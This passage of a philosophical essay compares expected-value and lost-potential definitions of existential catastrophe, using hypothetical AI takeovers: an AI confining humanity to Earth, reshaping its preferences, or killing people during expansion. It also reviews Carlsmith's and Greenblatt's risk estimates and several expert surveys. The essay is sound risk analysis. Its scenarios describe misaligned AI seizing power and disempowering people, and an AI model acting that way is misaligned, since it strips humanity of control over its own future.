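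The third reply is that keeping options open is valuable. In his talk, Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk and then take as long as it needs to work out which future would be best. He calls the second stage "the long reflection", and he notes that moral philosophers have so far worked much more on what to avoid than on what to aim for. If we do not yet know what to aim for, it seems a mistake to rank takeovers by how good their results are under our present moral theories. A takeover that leaves many futures open is better than one that fixes a single future, even if that future looks good to us.

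The reply is right that options matter, but expected value already includes most of their importance. Suppose humanity could build either of two civilisations, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing, and can't yet tell which is which. If an AI picks one now and makes it permanent, the expected value is 50. If people can choose later instead, and are sure to find out which is better and choose it, the expected value is 100. The extra 50 is the value of keeping both options, and it comes entirely from the chance that people will use them wisely.

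To distinguish lost potential from lost expected value, a defender has to say that options matter even when people would never use them, or would use them badly. Many of us think something like this about individuals, since a prisoner who would have stayed at home anyway still loses something when the door is locked. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, lends this view some support by describing humanity's potential as what it can achieve through the combined actions of every human. On a strict reading, people whom an AI supplied with a perfect future would have achieved none of it. A supporter of expected value can still answer that if freedom or achievement matters in itself, it belongs in the calculation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about, which can include both.

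A definition based on lost potential still has a practical advantage. Two people who value the reserve at 1 and at 60 will never agree on how much expected value the takeover removed, but they can readily agree that the people in the reserve can no longer settle other star systems, replace their ruler or decide how the universe is used. Listing these lost options is a good way to begin describing a takeover, but the list is not enough to rank takeovers. Counting options would not reveal the loss, because the people in the reserve still have endlessly many ways to arrange their lives on Earth. To rank takeovers, someone has to judge which of the lost options mattered and how likely humanity was to have used them well.

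## Applying a definition based on lost expected value

Expected value combines those two judgements, how good each future would be and how likely it was, in a single number. Greaves turns Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", into an inequality:

E[V, p] − E[V, pC] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, pX])

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the event someone wants to classify, such as a takeover that ends in the reserve.
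- V is the value of each possible future.
- p is the set of probabilities of those futures before the event, and pC is the same set adjusted on the supposition that C happens.
- E[V, p] is the expected value, the average of V weighted by p.
- X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, and pX is the set of probabilities adjusted for that.
- α (alpha) is a large fraction, less than 1.

The left side is how much the event lowers expected value, and the bracket on the right is how much extinction would lower it. An event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers expected value by more than a fraction α of the amount extinction would. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the threshold is vague, because the ordinary concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

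The subtraction also cancels out the pleasure of any aliens elsewhere, since it appears in every term. Greaves points out that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's shorter wording doesn't do this. Under that wording, if the universe were full of happy aliens, human extinction might remove only a small fraction of all expected value, and so might not count as an existential catastrophe.

Extinction is worth 0 on this scale, so the bracket is humanity's expected value before the event. If that value was 50 and a takeover lowers it to 20, the loss is 30 out of 50, or 60%. The takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

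### The six cases

Applying the formula requires probabilities. Suppose that before the takeover humanity has a 50% chance of a full good future, a 40% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the case in question. These odds are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

If the reserve is worth 1, the expected value beforehand is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 50.1. Once the AI has taken over and made the reserve permanent, the expected value falls to 1. Humanity has lost 49.1 out of 50.1, or 98%, so Case 1 is an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

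If the reserve is worth 60, the expected value is 50 + 6 = 56 before the takeover and 60 afterwards. The takeover raises expected value by 4 because humanity has escaped a 40% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks the reserve preserves most of what matters should slightly prefer it to the gamble.

| Case and assumed value | Expected value before | Expected value after | Loss as a share of what extinction would remove | Catastrophe? |
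|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The reserve, worth 1 | 50.1 | 1 | 98% | Yes |
| 1. The reserve, worth 60 | 56 | 60 | None (a gain of 4) | No |
| 4. One missing value, if values multiply (2) | 50.2 | 2 | 96% | Yes |
| 4. One missing value, if values average (78) | 57.8 | 78 | None (a gain of 20.2) | No |
| 5. Suffering (−50) | 45 | −50 | 211% | Yes |
| 6. A 1% way out of a reserve worth 1 | 50.2 | 2 | 96% | Yes |
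| 6. A 30% way out of a reserve worth 1 | 53.1 | 30.7 | 42% | No |

Each verdict in the table is the same whether α is 50% or 90%. Case 5 loses more than 100% of expected value because it is worse than extinction. Humanity loses the 45 points it could have expected and ends up 50 points below zero.

This definition gives the two versions of Case 6 different verdicts, as it should if the chance of escape matters. On these odds, the takeover stops counting as an existential catastrophe at the 90% threshold once the chance of escape passes about 4%, and at the 50% threshold once it passes about 26%. There still has to be a cutoff, but its position now depends on how much people stand to lose. If the reserve is worth 60, both versions of Case 6 are gains.

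Cases 2 and 3 have no assumed values, but the same odds give cut-offs for any outcome. An outcome worth less than about 5 is an existential catastrophe at either threshold. One worth between 5 and 26 counts only at the 50% threshold, and one worth more than about 56 is a gain. Someone who thinks present-day values would realise a fifth of what humanity could achieve would value Case 3 at 20, so their verdict would depend on the threshold. If value depends on resources, Case 2 is worth no more than the reserve and counts at both thresholds. If value lies mainly in people living well, the verdict on Case 2 depends on how far below 60 it should be valued because the humans' contentment is engineered.

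### When humanity's prospects were already poor

The starting odds could instead be a 1% chance of a full good future, an 89% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the reserve. If the reserve is worth 1, expected value is 1 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.1 before the takeover and 1 afterwards. The loss is 0.1 out of 1.1, or about 9%, so Case 1 is not an existential catastrophe. The reserve itself is unchanged, with the same ten billion people living the same lives under the same AI and cut off from the same stars.

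The effect of the starting odds is large but limited. A reserve worth 1 is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold if humanity's expected value beforehand was above 2, and at the 90% threshold if it was above 10. If the reserve had a 10% chance beforehand, the chance of a good future must have been above about 2% for the first threshold and 10% for the second, so only someone very pessimistic about humanity would deny that the reserve is a catastrophe. A reserve worth 60 is never a catastrophe at either threshold, because even if a perfect future had been certain, the loss would be only 40%.

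This dependence is a defect if "existential catastrophe" is supposed to describe a condition that people live in. A historian in the reserve could not tell from her own life whether she was living after an existential catastrophe. She would have to find out how promising the future had looked before the takeover.

A defender can reply that the definition classifies events, and events are changes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention that "catastrophe" in its classical sense meant a sudden turn. If humanity was almost certain to die out anyway, a takeover that left ten billion people alive was not much of a turn for the worse. This is a good answer, but an incomplete one, because the fraction of expected value lost doesn't measure how much is lost. On the pessimistic odds, extinction is an existential catastrophe even though it removes only 1.1 points, while a 40-point drop from a certain 100 to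 a certain 60 would not count.

Another reply is that the existential catastrophe happened before the takeover. Humanity's prospects may already have been poor because of, for example, a race to build AI systems that nobody could control. If that race reduced expected value from 50 to 1.1, it was the existential catastrophe, and the takeover only settled which bad outcome followed. But humanity's prospects may never have been good, in which case there may be no earlier event to blame. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that on some assumptions the risk of premature extinction is already high enough to make the expected value of the future low. If "unrecoverable" means that recovery is improbable, humanity might already be in an unrecoverable state.

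The comparison could also use a different starting point: what would have happened without the AI. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build a definition of this kind for AI agents. Their "baseline value" is the value people could expect if nobody deployed the agent. Their "orthogonal value" is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, where players construct buildings out of blocks, it might be the value of a world in which every block is random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, if

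V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the baseline, but η is close to zero. At η = 1, the agent has in effect undone everything that made the world suit human preferences. In a toy example, a simulated human moves around a grid towards a preferred square. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a score of 0.78 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.9.

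Marklund and colleagues rejected two more familiar reference points, the best and worst possible results. Comparing an agent with the best possible result doesn't distinguish a harmful agent from one that helps less than it could have. A malicious agent would aim for the worst possible result, but the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it does harm as a by-product of pursuing something else.

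This approach distinguishes between two reasons for pessimism. Suppose the 89% chance of extinction came almost entirely from AI, and humanity without AI could have expected a future worth 50. The reserve is then a 98% loss compared with the baseline, however likely the AI had been to kill everyone. If the 89% came from an approaching asteroid, the baseline was low too, and the reserve is no catastrophe. Most people would want to make that distinction, but it requires asking about the process of designing and deploying the AI, which is what Marklund and colleagues assess, rather than about a particular act by the AI. Their calculation also discounts later rewards. If the discounting is heavy enough, losing other galaxies millions of years from now would barely affect the result, and the reserve could be worth almost as much as the baseline.

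### The takeover and the decision to spare people

So far the "event" has been the whole sequence, from the takeover to the permanent reserve. Splitting it into two events changes the verdicts. Suppose humanity begins with a 50% chance of a full good future and a 50% chance of an AI takeover, after which the AI has a 10% chance of sparing humans and a 90% chance of killing them all. If the good future is worth 100, the reserve 1 and extinction 0, expected value at the start is 50.05. Immediately after the takeover, before anyone knows whether the AI will spare humans, expected value is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the takeover has removed 99.8% of it.

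Then the AI decides to spare humanity, and expected value rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, the existing expected value of humanity's future. The AI's decision qualifies, even though it restores less than 2% of the expected value that the takeover removed. If the AI had decided to kill everyone instead, that would have been a second existential catastrophe, because it would have removed the remaining 0.1.

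The term can apply to an AI's decision to confine humanity to one planet for ever because it compares humanity's prospects after the decision only with its prospects just before. Such a happy word may still sound grotesque here. Similarly, a captor's decision not to shoot is extremely good news for a hostage, even though the hostage remains captive.

Splitting the sequence also brings the two views of value closer together. If the reserve is worth 60, expected value starts at 53, falls to 6 after the takeover, and rises to 60, above where it started, when the AI spares everyone. The takeover removes 89% of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but falls just short of the 90% threshold. Two people who disagree about whether the reserve is a catastrophe can therefore agree that the takeover was one when it happened. They can also agree on trying to prevent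 it, since everyone was likely to die at that point.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest the origin of life as a historical example of a eucatastrophe, along with multicellular life and intelligence, so far as these were not inevitable. They also count passing any "great filter", a step that life is unlikely to get past. They call the chance of a future eucatastrophe "existential hope".

Greaves uses a simple model to show how existential hope and existential risk are related. Let S be a very good development, and suppose that a future without S is much worse than one with it, but still much better than extinction. If S is neither very likely nor very unlikely, expected value rises greatly when we learn that S will happen and falls greatly when we learn that it won't. S is then an existential eucatastrophe, its absence is an existential catastrophe, and any action that makes S more likely both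 reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If S was nearly certain, its absence is still a catastrophe but S is only the status quo, and if S was very unlikely, S is still a eucatastrophe but its absence is only the status quo.

She adds that not every possibility is naturally an "event". Founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond the Earth is an event, but never founding one is more like a non-event, although something that makes settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe. In Case 1, the AI seizes the rest of the universe, which is an event in the ordinary sense, so the restriction to events does not exclude it.

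### Whose probabilities?

Before the AI announced its decision, humans gave themselves a 10% chance of survival. But the AI may have known all along that it would spare them. If so, expected value relative to the AI's knowledge was already 1 after the takeover, and the announcement didn't change it. The announcement was therefore a eucatastrophe only relative to what humans knew.

A person's actual beliefs are a poor choice for the probabilities in the formula. Greaves notes that a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, might make someone far more pessimistic about humanity, and the tingle would then be an existential catastrophe. She prefers evidential probabilities, which are roughly those that a person's total evidence supports, whether or not the person has worked them out. These still vary between people and over time, because the evidence does. She accepts this, and mentions that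 one could use the evidence available to humanity as a whole.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the upheavals that very rapid AI progress might bring, also uses evidential probabilities. Its "grand challenges" are developments that significantly alter the expected value of the future, judged from the point of view of an idealised observer at the time. Marklund and colleagues instead use the uncertainty of the AI's designer, which has two sources. She may not know how the world works, and she may be uncertain about her own preferences, in the sense that she could write them down exactly given enough time but has not yet done so. Writers discussing takeovers usually assume that everyone knows what they want and is unsure only about what will happen, so the second source is easy to forget.

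Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities so that discovering bad news does not count as a catastrophe. In an online discussion of their report, several readers asked what these probabilities could be. One of the two authors replied that philosophers have written a great deal about the problem and that the report was not meant to depend on any particular solution. Anyone who disliked the word "objective" could instead imagine the probabilities that a well-informed, but not perfectly informed, outside observer would assign.

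Carlsmith raises the same difficulty in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* If an existential catastrophe is a large fall in subjective expected value, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be one, even though only our beliefs have changed. He would also want to set a standard of reasoning. Otherwise a person who calls an event 50% likely to be an existential catastrophe may be saying only that they are 50% confident about their own level of confidence. A more useful claim would be that there is a 50% chance they would be above 90% confident after thinking about it for six months.

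### Survivors who do not know they are confined for ever

Greaves examines the bad-news problem through an example called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and its subjects organise a resistance in the hope of overthrowing it. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. The question is whether it would be an existential catastrophe for the people to find out.

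The example works equally well in the reserve. Suppose the AI has promised to release the survivors when they are ready. They have reason to think there is a 30% chance that it will keep this promise, but it does not intend to. If the reserve is worth 1 and release would lead to a full good future worth 100, their expected value is 30.7. They then find a file showing that the AI plans to keep them there forever.

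Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways the world might be, given what the survivors know before they find the file. The AI will release them in 300 of these worlds and won't in the other 700. Suppose also that such a file turns up in 350 of the 700 worlds without release, and in 3 of the 300 worlds with release, where it is a forgery or an abandoned plan.

Conditioning means keeping only the worlds in which the event happens. That leaves 353 worlds, and the AI will release the survivors in 3 of them, less than 1%. Expected value falls from 30.7 to about 1.8, a loss of 94%. If the formula uses conditioning, the discovery of the file is an existential catastrophe.

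Most people would say that the catastrophe happened earlier, when the AI took over, and that the survivors have only just learnt about it. We get that verdict with counterfactual imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis described. We take each of the 1,000 worlds, including those without a file, and ask what would follow if a file turned up there and the AI's intentions stayed the same. The AI would still release people in the 300 worlds where it was already going to, so the file would be misleading there, and it still wouldn't release them in the other 700. Expected value stays at 30.7, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

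Imaging counts only what the event itself would bring about. If a file turned up, the AI would probably be planning to keep people for ever, but imaging doesn't count this because the plan would be an earlier cause of the file. The same applies to Carlsmith's small universe, since no discovery by astronomers makes the universe smaller.

Greaves compares the choice between conditioning and imaging to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a small sum. If you evaluate your options by conditioning, you should take one box, because people who do so usually get the large sum. If you use imaging, you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. Greaves favours imaging in the definition of existential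 catastrophe, but says that one could reasonably resist the intuition behind it.

Her reason for not insisting is that conditioning would not lead to bad decisions here. A participant in the online discussion worried that a definition like this would imply that people should keep expected value high by never investigating existential risks. But if the survivors look for a file and find nothing, 647 worlds remain, the AI will release them in 297, and expected value rises to about 46.4. Weighted by their probabilities, 1.8 and 46.4 average out at the survivors' original 30.7, so they cannot expect to improve their prospects by refusing to look.

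Tracking how the probabilities people assign to a good future change over time is not an adequate substitute for either operation. Extinction, the clearest existential catastrophe, would not count, because it leaves nobody whose probabilities could fall. A takeover would not count either if its victims kept hoping for release until the end.

For the six cases, conditioning and imaging give the same results, because the description of each event already fixes what follows it. "The AI takes over and permanently confines humanity to the reserve" is worth 1 on either method. The verdict therefore depends on how the event is described. If the 10% chance in the original odds is the chance of a takeover after which release has a 30% probability, then "the takeover" removes 42% of expected value and is not an existential catastrophe. The same event could also be described as "the takeover by an AI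 that will never release anyone", which removes 98% and is an existential catastrophe.

Evidential probabilities also cause trouble for catastrophes everyone already knows about. A century after the takeover, the survivors' evidence includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value, and the loss relative to their evidence is zero. Greaves calls this "the problem of old catastrophes". The natural solution is to use the evidence people had before the event and say that the takeover *was* an existential catastrophe when it occurred. She also notes a similar problem in the philosophy of science, where a long-known fact can't raise the probability of a new theory on the usual calculation, even though it can clearly support the theory. A solution to that problem should work here too.

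Objective chances avoid the difficulty, because the chance of release can fall to zero whether or not anyone knows about it. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two dates if the expected value calculated from these chances falls far enough between them. If physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, so the chances can't come from fundamental physics. Greaves instead considers the chances we recognise in ordinary descriptions of the world, as when we say that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads. President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even" could be true in the same sense.

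The drawback of using chances is that they require choosing a level of description, which is unusually awkward for an AI. A new AI ruler may have a 10% chance of sparing people at the level of politics, while at the level of its software the outcome may already be settled. Evidential probabilities therefore seem better for AI takeovers, since people using the term will rarely know what the software settles and must act on their evidence. Greaves also leans towards evidential probabilities, but her reason is the general complication of choosing a level, and she thinks other readers might reasonably prefer chances.

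### Judging after the fact

Greaves also considers a version of the definition that uses actual rather than expected value. In this version, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.

On this version, the verdict in Case 6 depends on what happens after the takeover, which is a catastrophe if nobody escapes. In Case 1, to know how much value the takeover destroyed, we need to know what would have happened without it. If the 40% chance of extinction in the original odds came from dangers unrelated to AI, then without the takeover humanity would have had a five in nine chance of a good future and a four in nine chance of extinction. So there is about a 56% chance that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, and otherwise it saved humanity, but the survivors could never find out which.

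Participants in the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report considered the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which one of them said had left only about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans alive. Humanity recovered, so in the end it did not lose most of its future. But if the chance of extinction at the time was, say, 80%, the eruption removed about 80% of expected value. At the 50% threshold, the eruption was therefore an existential catastrophe, and the survivors' later recovery was a eucatastrophe.

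After-the-fact definitions can also count events that nobody would think of as disasters. Greaves imagines helping someone across the road. The delay changes when various people meet, and therefore who is born, and a century later one of those people sets up a permanent dictatorship. Such a definition would count the help as an existential catastrophe because it led to the loss of most of humanity's future.

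One could try to exclude a good deed that happens to lead to disaster by counting only the harm within the event itself, just as we count a tsunami's deaths as part of its harm. But this would exclude nearly every existential catastrophe, because most of the loss lies in the long future that follows. The AI might confine humanity to the reserve without injuring anyone that day. One could instead require the loss to be reasonably predictable. Greaves observes that this is already close to an expected-value definition, and that it may be more natural to adopt one outright. She still thinks the after-the-fact definition is reasonable. Calling the good deed a catastrophe would not commit anyone to preventing such deeds, since failing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster.

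The choice between the two versions matters little to anyone trying to prevent a takeover, because a probable catastrophe is a large existential risk under either. It matters more to people judging a takeover in hindsight, and to forecasters, who need to know whether a question will resolve when an AI takes power or only when it can no longer be overthrown.

### Is the definition too hard to use?

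Carlsmith, who uses a looser definition, observes that including probabilities in this way requires premises about the future's current expected value. Nobody knows that figure. One commenter online said that the definition is true but needs translating before it has any practical meaning, and that extinction or lost potential should be the default. Another complained that it makes everything depend on the word "value", which is "opaque, slippery, and subject to wildly different interpretation". He suggested that an irrefutable proof that Christianity was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians.

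Imaging resolves the Christian example, since a proof would not make the religion false. The objection about value is harder to answer, and one author replied only that the report leaves value subjective on purpose. The need for exact probabilities is a less serious problem than it looks. In Case 1, someone who values the reserve at 1 only has to decide whether humanity's prospects were above 10 out of 100, and someone who values it at 60 doesn't need to estimate them at all. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing between 1 and 60, which is just as hard under the potential-based definition.

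Arepo also objects, but he favours calculating expected value and would like to drop the category of existential catastrophe. He thinks that sharp categories should mark differences in kind, and that a threshold for lost welfare marks only a difference in amount. He also shares Cremer and Kemp's unease about a category that includes a long and happy future on Earth. He notes that, under this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if everyone adopted a moral theory on which there is no need to create more happy people, even if this led only to a peaceful decision to stay on Earth.

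If value follows resources, a humanity that freely chose to stay on Earth would lose the same 98% as one that an AI confined there, as in Case 1. Someone who finds this absurd could count self-government as part of a future's value. But if it counts for enough that the voluntary choice is no longer a catastrophe, most of the future's value can't come from its resources. Comparing the two cases is a useful test of whether someone really accepts the left-hand column.

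Another participant in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report doubted whether improbable but enormous benefits should dominate the calculation. If most expected value comes from a small chance of something wonderful, an event that removes that chance also removes most of the value, and he was not sure he would call that event a catastrophe. Someone replied that existential risk had always included such events. People normally want the term to cover getting stuck on a path that stops further progress, even if billions of people on it have good lives. This is a fair account of how specialists have used the term, but it won't persuade someone who thinks they have used it badly.

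*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends treating existential catastrophe as a set of endpoints instead of a linear scale of damage, and gives separate probabilities for extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human agency. By contrast, a reader who learns only that a takeover would remove 98% of expected value cannot tell whether it would kill everyone or leave ten billion people in good health. The two methods are compatible, because a forecaster can publish the separate probabilities and let readers supply their own values. Someone who values the reserve at 1 and someone who values it at 60 can then use the same forecast.

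Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the definitions to agree most of the time. They intend the expected-value definition for unusual scenarios, and an AI that keeps humanity alive on a single planet is a very unusual scenario.

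## How the definition changes estimates of AI risk

If people would probably survive an AI takeover, whether most takeovers count as existential catastrophes depends on the definition. A forecaster's choice of definition can then change the reported risk severalfold.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs take over, literal human extinction is about 25% likely and about 50% of the people now alive will die in expectation. Two forecasters could accept both figures, and agree on an assumed 20% chance of takeover, but still report different risks. One uses an extinction-only definition and reports 20% × 25% = 5%. The other expects the same events but thinks every such takeover destroys most of humanity's potential, and so reports 20%. A person who only wants to know their own chance of being killed would get 20% × 50% = 10%, and any of these three figures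 could be reported as "the risk from AI".

The general formula is

risk = T × (e + (1 − e) × c)

where T is the probability of a takeover, e is the probability of extinction after a takeover, and c is the probability that a future with survivors counts as an existential catastrophe. An extinction-only definition sets c to 0. Someone who values the reserve at 1 sets c close to 1. Someone who values it at 60 might still count the worst futures with survivors. If one in five of them resembles Case 5, the risk is 20% × (25% + 75% × 20%), or 8%.

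An expected-value definition can give either of the first two forecasters' answers. Suppose a future without a takeover would certainly be worth 100, and all survivors of a takeover end up in the reserve. If the reserve is worth 1, a takeover cuts expected value from about 80 to 0.75, so it is an existential catastrophe and the risk is 20%. If the reserve is worth 60, a takeover cuts expected value from 89 to 45, a loss of 49%. This is just short of the lower threshold, so only the killing that might follow would count as an existential catastrophe, and the risk is 5%.

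### Where the 25% comes from

Greenblatt's figures are rough guesses from notes that he calls low-effort. He considers three ways in which people might die.

The most important is industrial expansion. AIs that covered the planet with industry might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably slow this down by less than a month. A very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough, as in Christiano's argument. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a wish. It might come from their own preferences or from trade with others who care about humans, such as aliens they expect to meet.

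Greenblatt also sees a 20% chance that a slight wish to keep humans alive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, several AIs might be racing each other, or an AI might never act on such a small priority. Multiplying the 85% chance that the wish exists by the 80% chance that it suffices gives about 70%. After allowing for AIs that care much more, and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that expansion causes human extinction and a further 10% chance that it kills a large fraction of humanity without causing extinction.

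The takeover adds roughly another 5% chance of extinction, because killing people might help an AI seize or keep power. The possibility that an AI wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that it effectively kills them, adds about 4%. The total chance of extinction is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people who die across all cases is around 50%.

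A commenter on the notes found the structure of the argument reasonable but could not put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" above 10–15%. Only about 1% came from preferences acquired in training, because the commenter thought that making an AI value humans for their own sake would require such good alignment work that a takeover would probably not have happened. Most of the rest came from the possibility that aliens might want humans to exist.

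Greenblatt agrees that if nothing motivated the AIs to keep humans alive, everyone would die. By the commenter's figures, at least 85% of takeovers would therefore lead to extinction. A forecaster who counts only extinction would then report a risk of at least 17% instead of 5%, while one who counts every takeover would still report 20%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to at most 3, so the choice of definition makes little difference to the estimate of someone who is pessimistic about survival.

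Greenblatt's 75% includes some futures much worse than Case 1, so it is not the probability of the reserve. He points out that an AI with only a very slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans while housing people in a shelter, or scan their brains and keep only the uploads. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than preserving human bodies, and uploads might need only about a trillionth of the total. A forecaster who adopts his number still has to judge how the survivors would live.

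### A premise for the value judgement

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* keeps the forecast and the value judgement apart. He sets out six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible price, AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65%).
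2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" (95%).

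The product is about 5%. Carlsmith published that figure in 2021 and raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, so the individual numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The structure is still useful because a reader who disagrees with the last claim can replace its probability. The first five claims give a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. Someone could agree with Carlsmith about everything AI systems will do up to 2070 but think disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if everyone dies. If that person replaced Carlsmith's 95% with Greenblatt's 25%, the total would be about 1.4%.

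Carlsmith says he has not thought very much about the sixth claim, and he invites readers to substitute their own definition. He says his concern is disempowerment that people did not choose, since sharing power with AI systems might ultimately be right if humanity knowingly decided to. Case 1 and Case 2 both clearly satisfy his fifth claim. The previous sections tried to determine whether they also satisfy the sixth.

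In an appendix he compresses the argument into three claims. The last, to which he gives a probability of 20%, is that AI systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". His overall estimate is again about 5%, but readers can no longer tell how much of the 20% is a prediction about AI and how much is a judgement about the value of a future in which humans are disempowered. Most published estimates combine the two in the same way.

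### "Drastically less than it could have been"

In May 2021, a survey on existential risk from AI went to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them replied. On average, they put the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety at about 30% (median 20%). The average was about 40% (median 30%) for the same outcome resulting from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from 2% to 98%.

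The survey's wording is close to a potential-based definition, and one respondent noticed the problem that Case 1 raises. The phrase could describe a great future, far better than the present, that might have been drastically better still. It could also describe a destroyed world or one of very negative value. The respondent answered 20% to both questions as a compromise, and would have answered higher for the broader meaning and lower for the narrower. The averages don't show how many others compromised or which meaning they chose.

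Another respondent's answer bears on Case 2. This person answered 50% to the question about AI systems that do not do what people intended, and that figure included futures in which AI shapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. The respondent added that such futures might not be a central example of a drastic loss. Someone who expected the same events but left these futures out would have given a lower number.

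Readers also disagreed about how large a loss must be to count as an existential catastrophe. The survey's author thought losing 10% of humanity's potential would qualify, but losing 0.1% would not quite. A commenter replied that some people would regard keeping 90% of the possible value as a triumph. Another cited Ord's view that very little of humanity's potential remains after an existential catastrophe, and suggested that most people have in mind a future reduced to 10% of its expected value or less. The author accepted that Bostrom's account of flawed realization also implies that only a small fraction remains, but still found it odd to say that losing 40% of the future's value is not an existential catastrophe.

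For someone who values the reserve at 60, the loss in Case 1 is exactly 40%. The reserve counts as an existential catastrophe for that person under the author's interpretation but not under Ord's. In defence, the author argued that the threshold makes no difference to anyone who expects a failure with advanced AI to destroy at least 98% of the future's value. This is true of people who value the reserve at 1, but it assumes they are right about how much the reserve is worth, which is where everyone else disagrees with them.

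A second survey from around the same time used a broader category. It included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, and it explicitly covered futures in which people survive but fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. Its estimates were lower than those of the first survey, with an average of 23% and a median of 10%, even though the broader category should have made them higher. Different people answered, which may explain much of the difference. But the researchers also suspected that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the clarifications.

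### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers a single question about the probability that AI would cause either human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

Comparing definitions requires separate probabilities for extinction and for a permanent AI takeover with survivors, but a question that joins the two with "or" gives only their combined probability. A researcher who expects a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of a permanent takeover with survivors will answer 5%. So will one who expects a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of such a takeover.

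"Similarly" is also ambiguous. The reserve is permanent, but respondents must again judge its value to decide whether it is as severe as extinction. A respondent who values it at 1 would include it, and one who values it at 60 might not. The argument for counting Case 2 is somewhat stronger, because the survivors have lost control of their own wishes as well as of their collective future. But a respondent who considers only how content the survivors are could exclude that case too.

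The article's main complaint was a different one and came from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom the organisers invited, and he declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Some asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Conditional questions, which make up almost all of Carlsmith's argument, are not misleading in themselves, but the answers become misleading when someone reports them without the condition.

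The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the ambiguity in its 2022 tournament by using a population threshold. Neither Case 1 nor Case 2 would count, since both have billions of survivors. The threshold is clear, but under it a forecaster who thought the reserve almost inevitable would have reported almost no risk.

### When survival is compatible with losing control

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction (a drastically reduced population for thousands of years), loss of autonomy and loss of control. They count the first three as failures to survive, but not loss of control alone. Humans who lose autonomy can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. If they lose only control, AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

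Case 1 is a loss of control in this sense, so it counts as survival. The paper's examples of survival include a future in which AIs seize the Earth but let humans flourish, with restrictions, in "a kind of wildlife refuge". It adds in a footnote that on some definitions this would not fully count as survival, because the AIs might severely restrict people's autonomy. Case 2 is harder to place, but it probably does not count as survival. The altered people still make choices every day, but by removing their wish for independence, the AI has taken away much of what makes those choices their own.

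Cappelen and colleagues also consider only the next few thousand years. If value follows resources, most of the case against the reserve is the loss of other galaxies over billions of years, and almost all of that loss would come after the period they consider.

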